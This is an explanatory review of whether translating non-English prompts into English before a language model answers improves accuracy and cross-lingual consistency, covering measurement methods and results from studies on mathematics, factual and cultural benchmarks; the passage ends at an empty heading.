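# Translating non-English prompts into English before a language model answers: effects on consistency, accuracy and fluency

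## How prompts are translated and how agreement between answers is measured

Large language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini accept questions in dozens of languages, but they learned mostly from text in a few of them. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, report that English makes up 46% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that resembles typical training data, compared with 5.8% for German and 0.7% for Swedish. Partly for that reason, a model may answer the same question differently in different languages. A common remedy is to translate the prompt into English, have the model answer that version and, if the user needs it, translate the reply back. Some researchers would translate every prompt, some would always keep to the user's language, and others would translate only where it seems to help.

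A physics question illustrates how a model's answers can differ between languages. The wave function of an electron beam is +1 at one point on a screen, where 100 flashes of light appear per minute, and the task is to find the intensity of flashes where it is +4, +2 and −2. Intensity is proportional to the square of the wave function, so the answer is 1,600, 400 and 400 flashes per minute. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) reproduces the Swahili version, along with part of the working of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. In that working, the model fails to settle on a meaning for *miale*, the Swahili word for the flashes, trying "force" and then "current". In a hypothetical pair of answers, the model gives 1,600, 400 and 400 in English but 400, 200 and −200 in Swahili, because it takes *miale* to mean a current proportional to the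 wave function.

### Ways of putting the question to the model

Direct prompting means giving the model a question in its original language, such as Swahili, without translating it. Test questions usually come with instructions, and studies differ in which language they use for these. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) used instructions in the language of the question. Where none existed, they translated English instructions with Google Translate, which they acknowledged generally gives worse results than a native speaker would write. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of facts about Nigeria, keeps its instructions in English and changes only the language of the question. Scores for direct prompting can therefore be affected by errors in translated instructions or by the use of English instructions.

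Pre-translation means translating the whole prompt into English before the model answers it. When the same model translates and answers, this is called self-translation. Etxaniz and colleagues introduced self-translation using two calls to the model. Their models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first call included four sample translations before the text to be translated. They translated each field of a test item separately (a premise and a hypothesis, for instance) and used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. The second call contained only the English translation. For the physics question, the model would have to produce the word "flashes" in the first call, then do the physics in the second without seeing *miale*.

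A model that does follow instructions can do all of this in one call, as Etxaniz and colleagues anticipated. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, using a single prompt in the user's language that asks the model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. In one sample output, the model was asked in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. It translated the question correctly, answered "University of Buenos Aires", and put that into Italian. The right answer is the National University of La Plata. The one-call route is easier to set up than the two-call route, but the model still has the original text in its context while it answers, which matters for agreement.

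External translation uses a separate system, such as Google Translate or another language model, to translate the prompt. Older papers call this "translate-test". Etxaniz and colleagues tested both self-translation and external translation with NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. They compared the two because a dedicated translator has usually learned from large amounts of paired text that the answering model never saw, and this extra training data might explain any improvement from external translation. If self-translation also helps, the model must have had abilities that direct prompting failed to bring out.

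Either kind of pre-translation leaves the answer in English. Return translation puts it into the user's language, and may use a different system from the one that translated the question. Numbers and multiple-choice letters don't need this step, so Etxaniz and colleagues could leave it out, but a person who asked for medical advice in Swahili would want it. Direct prompting normally needs no return translation, although models sometimes reply in English without being asked to. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) tracks how often this happens.

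All of these methods differ from leaving the prompt untranslated and asking the model to reason, or to reply, in English. For example, gpt-oss-20b reasoned in English over a Swahili prompt. It noted that the question was in Swahili, proposed to translate it, copied out part of the Swahili, and then guessed at single words, so it never had an English question to answer. *NaijaFacts* tests English replies by changing one word of the prompt, which then asks for an answer "in English" while the question stays in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Nigerian Pidgin. One-call self-translation is similar, but it produces a complete English version of the prompt before the model starts on the answer. A model that reasons at length may produce such a version without being asked, in which case direct prompting includes a hidden self-translation.

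Two other variants keep some of the original language. Partial translation converts only certain parts of a prompt, such as the instruction, while selective translation converts only the prompts where translation should help.

### When two answers count as the same

Cross-lingual consistency, for a pair of languages, is the share of questions on which the model gives equivalent answers in both. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the answers to question $i$ in languages $A$ and $B$, and $s$ is 1 when they are equivalent and 0 when they are not, then over $n$ questions

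$$C(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(a_i,b_i).$$

The consistency measure does not take into account whether answers are correct. In an example from Ohmer and colleagues, the correct answer is Rabat, and a model that replies "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German is wrong in both languages but still counts as consistent. The measure also does not take into account whether the answers should match. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal, where a good answer in Japanese may well differ from a good answer in English.

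The main difficulty is deciding $s$. For multiple-choice questions, researchers compare the letters. For short factual answers, Ohmer and colleagues listed accepted variants (Berlin, Berlino, Berlijn) and required both answers to be in the same list. Wrong answers that appear in no list have to match character for character, so the same mistake spelled two ways can count as a disagreement. Diskind and colleagues instead asked a language model whether both answers convey the same core fact. This method handles spelling differences but introduces errors of its own. Researchers must also decide how to treat a right answer in the wrong language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* scores a correct reply in English differently from a correct reply in the language of the question, a distinction that a pure consistency measure doesn't capture.

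For $k$ languages, the usual summary is the average over all pairs:

$$\bar{C}=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{A<B}C(A,B).$$

The sum leaves out each language paired with itself, since that agreement would always be 100% and would inflate the average. With 17 languages there are 136 pairs. Many papers, including the 2026 comparison by Qi and colleagues, report only agreement with English, which uses 16 of those pairs. That average can differ from the average over all pairs. If the Swahili and Yoruba answers each agree with the English ones on 80% of questions, they may agree with each other on as few as 60%.

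A stricter measure counts a question as consistent only if the answers in every language agree. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no votes posed in German, French, Italian and Romansh, where GPT-5.4 scored 97.9% and a Mistral model 50.0%. The measure excludes refusals, and the Mistral model refused 42% of the Romansh queries, so for many votes its score is based on fewer than four answers.

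Some agreement happens by chance. A model that guesses evenly among $m$ options will give the same answer in two languages $1/m$ of the time, or 25% with four options, and favoring some options raises that rate. In the same study, the models Qwen and Grok both score 83.3% agreement. Qwen answered yes to about half of the votes in every language, while Grok answered yes to between 6% and 17%. If each model had answered at random at those rates, all four languages would have agreed on roughly 12% of votes for Qwen and 61% for Grok. A standard correction subtracts chance agreement from the observed figure and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. It gives about 0.81 for Qwen and 0.57 for Grok.

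### Comparing whole rankings

Looking only at final answers also discards near misses. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a measure called RankC that compares the model's full order of preference. It requires a fixed list of $N$ candidate answers, which the model ranks by probability in each language. For every $j$ from 1 to $N$, one takes the top $j$ candidates in both languages and computes their overlap:

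$$P@j=\frac{1}{j}\left|\{c_1,\dots,c_j\}\cap\{c'_1,\dots,c'_j\}\right|.$$

The score for one question is a weighted average of these overlaps, with weights that fall off steeply so that the top of the ranking dominates:

$$\text{consist}(q,q')=\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j\,P@j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{N-k}}.$$

RankC for two languages is the mean of this score over all questions. In the paper's worked example, the model is asked for the original language of *The Godfather*. It ranks the answers Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The top answers match, so $P@1=1$. Only Italian is in both top twos, so $P@2=1/2$, and the full lists contain the same answers, so $P@3=1$. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.88. RankC does not penalise the shared top answer for being wrong.

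RankC scores are easy to misread as shares of matching answers. Qi and colleagues treat about 63% as the mark of high consistency, because with ten candidates the top answer alone carries that much of the weight. But a shared top answer also counts as a match in the top two, the top three and every longer list, so a model whose top answers always match scores at least about 79%. A model that swaps its first and second choices between two languages on every question still scores 37%, even though its top answers never match. Scores also depend on the number of candidates, with random rankings scoring about 16% with ten candidates and 38% with four. In the 2026 comparison, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scores 39% on a factual test with around ten candidates and 66% on a four-option exam, and a good part of that gap comes from the format.

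The measure can be used in fewer cases than simple matching. It requires the model's probabilities, which the providers of many leading models do not release, and it cannot score open-ended replies. For those, the 2026 study used semantic similarity instead.

### Equal accuracy is not agreement

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still often give different answers in each. Suppose it gets 74% of questions right in English and 74% in Swahili. It misses 26 questions in 100 in each language, but these may not be the same 26. If the two sets don't overlap at all, the model is right in both languages on only 74 + 74 − 100 = 48 questions, or about 65% of the 74 it gets right in each language.

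| Out of 100 questions, 74 right in each language | Least overlap | Unrelated errors | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 48 | 55 | 74 |
| Right in only one | 52 | 38 | 0 |
| Wrong in both | 0 | 7 | 26 |
| Right in both, as a share of right in at least one | 48% | 59% | 100% |
| Right in both or wrong in both | 48% | 62% | 100% |
| Cross-lingual consistency | 48% | 55–62% | 74–100% |

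The last row gives ranges because two wrong answers may or may not be the same. Published measures handle those cases differently. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, divides the number of questions answered correctly in both languages by the number answered correctly in at least one, so it ignores shared errors. Comparing each local language with English, it finds an overlap below 50% even for the best models of the time. *BenchMAX* (2025) also counts questions answered wrongly in both languages as agreement, whether or not the wrong answers match, and reports scores mostly above 75% for two strong open models. The two results are not directly comparable because the formulas differ, and some of the gap also comes from differences in the tests' difficulty and subject.

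Accuracy limits consistency. Ohmer and colleagues point out that if a model answers 80% of questions correctly in one language and 60% in another, its consistency cannot exceed 80%, and that a model with perfect accuracy in both is automatically consistent. A method that raises accuracy will therefore tend to raise consistency too, and separating this effect from any direct effect on consistency requires a statistical adjustment.

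### Why pre-translation should raise agreement anyway

Pre-translation also has a more mechanical effect. Let $T$ be the translator, $M$ the model, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ the same question in two languages. Direct prompting compares $M(q_A)$ with $M(q_B)$, while pre-translation compares $M(T(q_A))$ with $M(T(q_B))$. If the translator turns both versions into the same English string, and the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, then the two answers are identical and consistency is 100%, whether or not the answer is correct. If every language version of the question about Stiglitz had become the same English sentence, such a model would have answered Buenos Aires in every case.

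Agreement is thus expected to rise after pre-translation, and the rise alone is weak evidence that the answers have improved. Pre-translation also makes mistakes harder to detect. When a model answers separately in each language, a discrepancy can alert a reviewer to a mistake, though some mistakes occur even when the answers agree. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) reports 225 wrong answers among 11,401 cases in which English and another language agreed. When prompts in all languages are translated into one English question, an error is repeated in every language, so comparing the answers reveals few mistakes.

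One reason real systems fall short of 100% agreement is that translations differ. In another of the outputs from Diskind and colleagues, a Japanese question about the Preconsa district was translated into English as one about a "Prikon district", about which the model had no information. Sometimes the test question is already faulty before it is translated into English. Native speakers who checked the machine-translated Swahili prompts of *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found wrong tenses and poorly chosen words, and no translator can restore meaning that the question has already lost. Even rewording that preserves the meaning may change the answer. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, GPT-3.5 gave consistent answers to an English question and its English paraphrase only 61.5% of the time, according to Ohmer and colleagues. Two good translations of one question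 can easily differ as much as two paraphrases. In the one-call form of self-translation, the inputs are never identical because each still contains the original text.

Random sampling is another source of disagreement. By default, most systems draw each piece of text at random from the probable options, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less probable ones. Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same downhill questions twice in identical English, and its answers matched 88.9% of the time at a low temperature of 0.2. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, think such noise accounts for most differences between languages. As they combined more samples per question, up to ten, answers in different languages grew steadily closer. They estimate that for 90–95% of their test items, the model's most probable answer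 is the same in both languages but has a lower probability in one. If that holds generally, repeated sampling in the user's own language would provide some of the agreement that people seek from translation.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces random variation between answers, but it can make a model repeat the same wrong answer. Asked when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti began (in 1992), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years averaging 1991.7 at the default setting, with a spread of 8.4 years; at zero it always gave 1986. Piratla and colleagues note that even at zero, rounding in the hardware can change a model's probabilities between runs of the same prompt. Studies also use different settings. Etxaniz and colleagues translated with greedy decoding, while Diskind and colleagues kept the defaults, typically a temperature of 1.0. Unless a study reports how much answers vary when the same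 prompt is repeated, readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement is due to language.

Translating answers back into the user's language can make identical English answers differ. *Investigating Information Inconsistency in Multilingual Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) examines an older kind of system that retrieves passages and extracts answers from them. Of 146 questions, 66 got inconsistent answers across languages, but only three of those involved conflicting facts. Some of the other inconsistencies came from translating the answers, especially personal names, which do not always take the same form in languages such as Spanish and Japanese. A study that compares the English answers before they are translated back will report higher agreement than users see.

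## The case for translating every prompt into English

The case for translating every prompt into English rests mainly on accuracy, though answers should also agree more across languages as a result. Language models tend to understand and reason best in English, the main language of their training text, so a question asked in Telugu gets a worse answer than the same question asked in English. Translating a question is often easier than answering it, and translation software can handle many languages in which language models do badly. Translation could therefore give Telugu speakers close to English-level results without retraining the model, and speakers of the worst-served languages would gain the most. Translating every prompt also means developers don't have to predict which ones need it.

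### Ability that direct prompting leaves unused

Etxaniz and colleagues introduced self-translation in a 2023 study of two families of Meta models. They tested four sizes of XGLM, which was trained on text in many languages, and three sizes of LLaMA, which was trained mostly on English. The five tasks were picking the cause or effect of an event, choosing the right ending for a story, judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and solving school mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks, excluding questions asked in English.

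| Model (parameters) | Direct prompting | Self-translation | External translation (NLLB-200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 0.6B | 39.6% | 39.9% | 43.2% |
| XGLM 1.7B | 41.6% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| XGLM 2.9B | 42.4% | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| XGLM 7.5B | 43.4% | 45.9% | 47.6% |
| LLaMA 7B | 40.6% | 43.4% | 50.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 40.1% | 42.3% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA 30B | 43.1% | 46.6% | 54.2% |

Self-translation beat direct prompting on average in all seven models, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. The gains look small partly because four of the tasks offer only two or three options, so guessing would average about 37%. LLaMA 30B scored about 6 points above that level with direct prompting and about 10 points above it with self-translation. Six other model families also improved, and LLaMA 2 7B gained the most, at 4.4 points. The models were therefore capable of more than they achieved with direct prompting.

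The mathematics scores suggest that some of that ability comes from skill learned mostly in English. With direct prompting, LLaMA 7B solved 5.0% of the non-English problems, while XGLM 7.5B, despite its broader language training, solved 0.8%. LLaMA's skill evidently carried over to other languages, but only partly, since it solved 13.6% of the problems in English.

External translation did better still, and comparing it with self-translation shows roughly how much of its benefit comes from the translation system's own language ability. For LLaMA 30B, translation with NLLB-200 raised the average by 11.1 points over direct prompting, while self-translation raised it by only 3.5. For XGLM 7.5B, a more multilingual model, the gains were 4.2 and 2.5 points. Etxaniz and colleagues expected larger models to catch up with dedicated translators. The gap between self-translation and external translation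 shrank with model size in XGLM, from 3.3 points to 1.7, but stayed at around 7 in LLaMA.

Self-translation also helped least in the languages that had the most to gain. LLaMA 30B solved none of the Telugu mathematics problems with direct prompting, 0.4% after translating them itself and 25.6% after NLLB-200 had translated them. In Swahili the figures were 5.2%, 6.4% and 32.0%. A model that handles a language very poorly cannot translate from it either, so helping Telugu speakers with models like these required a separate translator.

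### Mathematics problems in ten languages

The best-known results in favor of translation come from *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper used the same mathematics test, MGSM, which has 250 school word problems in each of ten languages besides English. Its main model was a late-2023 version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. Newer models have long overtaken it, but the pattern in its scores is still instructive.

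| Method (ChatGPT, MGSM) | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, reasoning in its language | 49.9% | 10.0% (Telugu) | 70.0% (Spanish) |
| Original question, reasoning in English | 61.1% | 26.0% (Telugu) | 75.2% (Spanish) |
| External translation with NLLB | 61.0% | 44.4% (Thai) | 71.6% (Spanish) |
| Self-translation | 70.2% | 42.8% (Telugu) | 78.8% (Spanish) |
| External translation with Google Translate | 73.9% | 67.2% (Telugu) | 76.8% (German) |

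The language of the question and the language in which the model reasons both change between the first row and the last. Asking ChatGPT to reason in English about the untranslated question accounts for 11.2 of the 24 points. Google's translation adds the other 12.8, but the gain varies widely by language: it is 0.8 points in Spanish, or two problems out of 250, and 41.2 points in Telugu.

The benefit depends heavily on the translator. Translating with NLLB gave no average improvement over reasoning in English about the untranslated question, and its accuracy was 12.9 points lower than with Google. NLLB helped in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, made no difference in French, and lowered accuracy in the other six languages. Liu and colleagues also scored each translation by how closely its wording matched the English version of the test, and found that closer matches generally went with higher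 accuracy.

With its own translations, ChatGPT scored on average within 4 points of what it scored with Google's. It scored one to three points higher with its own in five languages, including Swahili, but a difference that small on 250 problems could easily be chance. In Telugu it scored 24 points lower. The open model Llama-2-70B-Chat did far worse with its own translations, averaging 34.6% against 53.3% with Google's, and 4.8% against 50.8% in Telugu. By late 2023, self-translation was a reasonable substitute for a good external translator in some models but not in others.

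Translating prompts into English with Google Translate cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst languages from 60 points to 9.6, so Telugu speakers would have got nearly the same accuracy as German speakers. The model may still have solved different problems in each language, because two languages can have equal scores but different errors.

The averages do set some limits on cross-lingual consistency, though. When ChatGPT reasoned in the language of the question, it solved 175 problems in Spanish and 25 in Telugu. On at least 150 problems, one answer was right and the other wrong, so consistency could not exceed 40%. After Google translated the questions into English, ChatGPT solved 190 and 168, so it got at least 108 right in both, and consistency was between 43% and 91%. Consistency between Spanish and Telugu must therefore have risen, but possibly by as little as 3 points. For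 Spanish and German, whose scores were already close, the possible ranges are 36–96% before translation and 53–99% after, so the averages cannot show whether consistency rose.

### Failures to understand the question

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Deokhyung Kang and colleagues propose an explanation for the gap between languages. They study models that write out their reasoning at length, usually in English whatever the language of the prompt, before they answer. Such a model has to understand the question, reason about it, and write its answer in the user's language, and it could fail at any of these steps. When gpt-oss-20b had trouble with the Swahili word *miale*, it failed at the first step, understanding the question.

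To measure failures of understanding, the researchers began the model's working for it with a sentence such as "I understand the question as", followed by the benchmark's own English text. Any improvement indicates how often the model had misread the original. To measure failures at the last step, they took the answer from the model's working instead of its final reply. They attributed the rest of the gap to the reasoning step, so they never measured reasoning failures directly.

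The two interventions may overlap, so each one's contribution is an average of its effect alone and its effect on top of the other. If $S_0$ is accuracy with neither, $S_U$ with the English text, $S_T$ with the answer taken from the working, and $S_{UT}$ with both, then the contribution of understanding is

$$\phi_U=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_U-S_0)+(S_{UT}-S_T)\right].$$

On the easiest set of problems, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. Giving the model the English text raised the Swahili score to 88.0%. Taking the answer from the model's working alone raised it only to 31.7%, and doing both raised it to 90.1%. By the formula, understanding accounts for about 58.6 points, or 87% of the gap, writing the answer for 3%, and reasoning for the remaining 10%.

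This largely held for harder problems. On a set that included competition mathematics, the English text raised Qwen3-4B's Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to its 53.9% in English. Across ten languages and five models, the better a model translated a language into English, the closer its mathematics score in that language came to the score in its best language, with a correlation of 0.95. Both abilities probably depend on how much text in that language the model was trained on, so the correlation does not prove that one causes the other.

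The explanation fits low-resource languages best. In German, Qwen3-4B scored 8.5 points lower than in English, and using the English text recovered only 1.6 of those points. Kang and colleagues gave more weight to languages with larger gaps when they combined results, so their overall finding that understanding is the main cause mostly reflects languages such as Swahili.

A good translator provides most of the benefit of a perfect English version, which a real system doesn't have. Qwen3-4B averaged 89.4% over ten languages when GPT-4.1 translated the prompts, against 81.1% without translation and 91.9% with the benchmark's own English. In Swahili it reached 85.3% with GPT-4.1's translations. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026), a later study with a different set of languages and harder problems, reports a rise from 44.9% to 55.4% when the same model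 received translations of every prompt. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the model saw the original prompt alongside the English, which might have let it catch some translation errors that it would miss with the English alone.

Better models have less to gain. The table shows Swahili scores on the easiest problems.

| Model | Original prompt | With the benchmark's English text added | Gain |
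|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.2% | 67.7% | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 88.0% | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 93.3% | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 92.0% | 18.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 88.8% | 10.1 |

Translating every prompt with GPT-4.1 did not raise gpt-oss-20b's average score on these problems (88.0% before and 87.9% after). Scores rose by 7.7 points in Swahili and 4.5 in Telugu, but fell by 3.2 in Bengali and 2.7 in Korean. Some of these changes may be noise, since the English score also moved by 2.1 points. On a second test, of science and engineering questions, the average rose from 75.2% to 76.8%. Translating every prompt is thus easiest to justify for small models and low-resource languages, and the case for it weakens as models improve in more languages.

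### Test questions that began in English

The most serious objection to this evidence is that the Telugu problems in MGSM are translations of English ones, so translating them back partly restores the original text. The model then works with wording that it handles well and may have seen in training, while direct prompting uses a translation that a native speaker might find stilted. A question first written in English is also unlikely to depend on anything that English cannot easily express. Liu and colleagues found a link between accuracy and closeness to the English wording, which would be expected if restoring the original helps, but equally if good translations help. The rise from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili has the same problem, because the model was given the benchmark's English text, which no user could supply.

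Researchers on this side of the debate acknowledge that relying on translated tests is a problem. Etxaniz and colleagues note that human translators produced all of their test sets, which can distort results for methods involving machine translation. They say tests written in each language would be more realistic but are scarce. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about their benchmarks and add that translated tests miss much of what is specific to a culture.

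Earlier work shows that using a translated test set can change a study's conclusion. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020), Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre trained models on translated text to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models improved on translated test sets but showed no clear improvement on original ones. That experiment translated the training data, not the prompts. In *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (2023), Artetxe and other colleagues argue that the distortions identified in 2020 put translating the test questions at a disadvantage, so they cannot explain that method's high scores. They concede that already translated text might be easier to translate than original text, a concession that applies directly to MGSM. Their results also cover classification by an older type of model.

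A fair test of translation needs questions that people first wrote in their own languages. Liu and colleagues took requests in ten languages, up to 100 per language, from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. They compared replies to the original requests with replies produced by translating each request into English with Google Translate and translating the answer back. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 10. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, replies produced through translation won more often in all ten languages, so the model's benefit from translation was not only a result of using test questions that had themselves been translated. For ChatGPT, replies to the original requests won more often in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, and results were mixed in low-resource languages. The ratings covered helpfulness and detail as well as accuracy, and translating the answers back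 may have lowered their scores, which makes Llama's result more impressive and ChatGPT's harder to interpret.

The two models split the same way on XL-Sum, a test of summarizing news articles. Liu and colleagues list it among the translated benchmarks but say elsewhere that it reflects local context and is not simply a translation from English. Translation with Google lowered ChatGPT's score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, from 32.5 to 30.6 in high-resource languages and from 29.9 to 28.9 in low-resource ones. It raised Llama's scores from 30.1 to 33.1 and from 26.8 to 36.7. In low-resource languages, English instructions alone raised Llama's score to 35.3, so most of the gain there did not require translating the articles. On exam questions that depend on local culture, translation also always helped Llama but only sometimes helped ChatGPT.

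Results on translated tests seem to carry over to native tests better for some subjects than for others. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, ranked 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU, a widely used English exam, and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, reached 0.89 for native exams that share much of MMLU's curriculum, but only 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. The Swedish test's format may explain part of the difference, since it was the only test without multiple-choice answers. The study compared models rather than prompting methods, so it bears on pre-translation only by analogy. School mathematics is closer to shared curriculum than to local knowledge, so there is some reason to expect the gains on MGSM to hold for problems first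 written in Telugu or Swahili. However, none of these studies tested pre-translation on such problems.

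## The case for answering in the original language

Three arguments support direct prompting. Models that have learned enough languages may no longer need the translation step. Models may also recall some facts more easily in the language in which they learned them. Finally, some questions properly have different answers in different places, so translating them into English could erase a difference that matters to the user. Experiments can test the first two arguments, which are about accuracy, but the third is partly about values.

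### Models that no longer need the step

Translation can introduce errors, and Etxaniz and colleagues acknowledge that self-translation is substantially slower than direct prompting. If a model understood Korean as well as English, translating a Korean question could only do harm. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) gave an early sign that models might reach this point. Google's PaLM-540B, reasoning step by step, scored about as well on untranslated mathematics problems as on English translations of them. This held even in Bengali and Swahili, which made up less than 0.01% of its training text.

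Two years later, *Breaking the Language Barrier* (Intrator, Halfon and colleagues, 2024) reported the largest test, comparing direct prompting with pre-translation in 108 languages on two sizes of PaLM 2. Google has long since replaced that model, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it challenged the then-standard practice of pre-translation.

Goldenberg and Aizenberg (2024), two of the researchers, describe the method in their summary of the work, *Pre-translation vs. direct inference in multilingual LLM applications*. Three of the six benchmarks had fixed answer options: XCOPA (causes and effects), XStoryCloze (story endings) and BeleBele (reading comprehension). The other three required the model to write something: XL-Sum (news summaries), and TyDiQA-GP and XQuAD (questions about a passage). Google's translation service translated the prompts into English and the written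 answers back into the original language.

Written answers are hard to score fairly. In reading tests such as XQuAD, the reference answer is often a phrase copied from the original passage. A model that reads that passage can copy the same phrase, but an answer translated back from English may be correct and still be worded differently. The researchers therefore scored the answers in the original language, then translated the directly prompted answers and the reference answers into English and scored again. For the larger model, PaLM2-L, direct prompting scored higher both times.

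PaLM2-L did better overall with direct prompting in 94 of the 108 languages. Pre-translation was consistently better in seven, all of them low-resource: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga. But the model did better with direct prompting in more than 85% of low-resource languages, and in 63% the advantage exceeded 5%.

The count of 94 treats a tiny advantage the same as a large one. Goldenberg and Aizenberg prefer counting languages because averages can mislead too. On XQuAD, the smaller PaLM 2 model had a higher average with direct prompting because of large gains in Chinese and Thai, but pre-translation did better in more languages. The evidence is also thinner for some languages. XCOPA covers only 11 languages and XL-Sum 44, according to Liu and colleagues, so many of the 108 were tested on only some of the six benchmarks.

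It is also unclear how far the result applies to other models. Google researchers tested a Google model, and they note that earlier studies favored pre-translation for GPT-3, GPT-4 and the original PaLM. *Beyond English* (2025) cites their finding but reports that partial translation beat both direct prompting and full pre-translation in its own tests.

Results from newer models are mixed. Translating easy mathematics problems with GPT-4.1 did not change gpt-oss-20b's average score, as the argument predicts for a capable model. But *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that English still helps with general knowledge. On questions that do not depend on any particular culture, every model had a higher estimated ability in English than in any of 13 other languages. The gap averaged 0.79 on the paper's ability scale but was smaller for Chinese (0.44) and French (0.37). Translating a question into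 English adds errors, which could cancel out a small advantage like the one over French.

The benefit of translation also depends on a model's training data. Liu and colleagues tested two models that are strong in both Chinese and English, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Yi-34B-Chat, on Chinese versions of the benchmarks they gave ChatGPT and Llama. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when Google Translate translated the questions into English, compared with asking and reasoning in Chinese.

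| Chinese test | Llama-2-70B-Chat | ChatGPT | Yi-34B-Chat | Qwen1.5-72B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | +19.2 | +8.8 | +6.0 | −1.6 |
| Cause or effect of an event | +21.4 | +3.8 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | +18.0 | +10.8 | +7.0 | +17.4 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | +14.4 | +17.4 | +27.2 | −3.8 |
| Short factual answers | +30.4 | +18.6 | +11.5 | +9.9 |
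| News summaries | +10.2 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| Average | +18.9 | +9.5 | +8.9 | +2.1 |

Llama, which learned mostly from English, gained from translation on every test. Qwen lost on four of the six, but its losses on the mathematics and cause-and-effect tests are small enough to be chance, since each test had at most 500 questions. Qwen did better when it received the question in Chinese and reasoned in English, averaging 65.7 against 64.2 with translation. Yi gained almost as much from translation as ChatGPT, so a model can be strong in Chinese and still do better in English. For all four models, translation helped least or hurt most on news summaries, which Liu and colleagues consider more dependent on language than the other tests.

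### Knowledge that depends on the language of the question

Even a model that does better in English overall might answer some questions better in another language. It learns facts from text, and most text about Basque singers, for example, is presumably in Basque. But if the model stored each fact independently of language, it could recall that fact equally well in any language it understood.

*BertaQA* (2024) compares models' answers to the same questions in Basque and English, some about Basque culture and others about the wider world. Most models did worse in Basque on both kinds. The exception was a version of Llama 2 with further training on Basque text, which did better in Basque on the local questions and better in English on the global ones. This is good evidence for answering in the original language because the model's extra knowledge clearly came from Basque text. Some of that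 knowledge carried over to English, since the Basque training also improved the model's English answers to the local questions.

The advantage seems to come more from the language of the question than from the language of the reply. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that almost all the models it tested answered Chinese and Korean factual questions better in the original than in English translation. The Llama 3 models did better with the original questions even though they replied mostly in English to both versions. The models' knowledge may be tied to the language, or the translation may have lost something, such as the usual form of a name. Either would be a reason not to translate the questions first.

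Whether answering in the original language helps seems to depend on how capable the model is. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found that on questions about particular regions, all four frontier models were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate in the original language than in English, but 18 of 20 open-weight models were more accurate in English. Stronger models may read other languages well enough to use what they learned in them.

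This is compatible with the general advantage of English reported in *The Masked Advantage*. A model asked about Korean customs in Korean may find the relevant facts more easily but understand the question less well. If the two effects cancel out, its scores in Korean and English will be equal and won't show the benefit of asking in Korean. In a weaker model, the difficulty of understanding Korean may outweigh that benefit.

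Other evidence suggests that a country's main language is not always the best one for questions about that country. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested models on 49,280 questions about nine countries in seven languages. Models often did better on questions about China, India and Japan than on questions about Germany or Spain, even though they performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi. They also often answered questions about a culture better in English than in that culture's main language. Much of a model's information about India could come from English text, in which case translating a Hindi question into English might bring it closer to the text the model learned from. *MultiLoKo* found that models usually did better on local questions when asked in the local language, but Hindi was an exception.

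#### Exams and real requests

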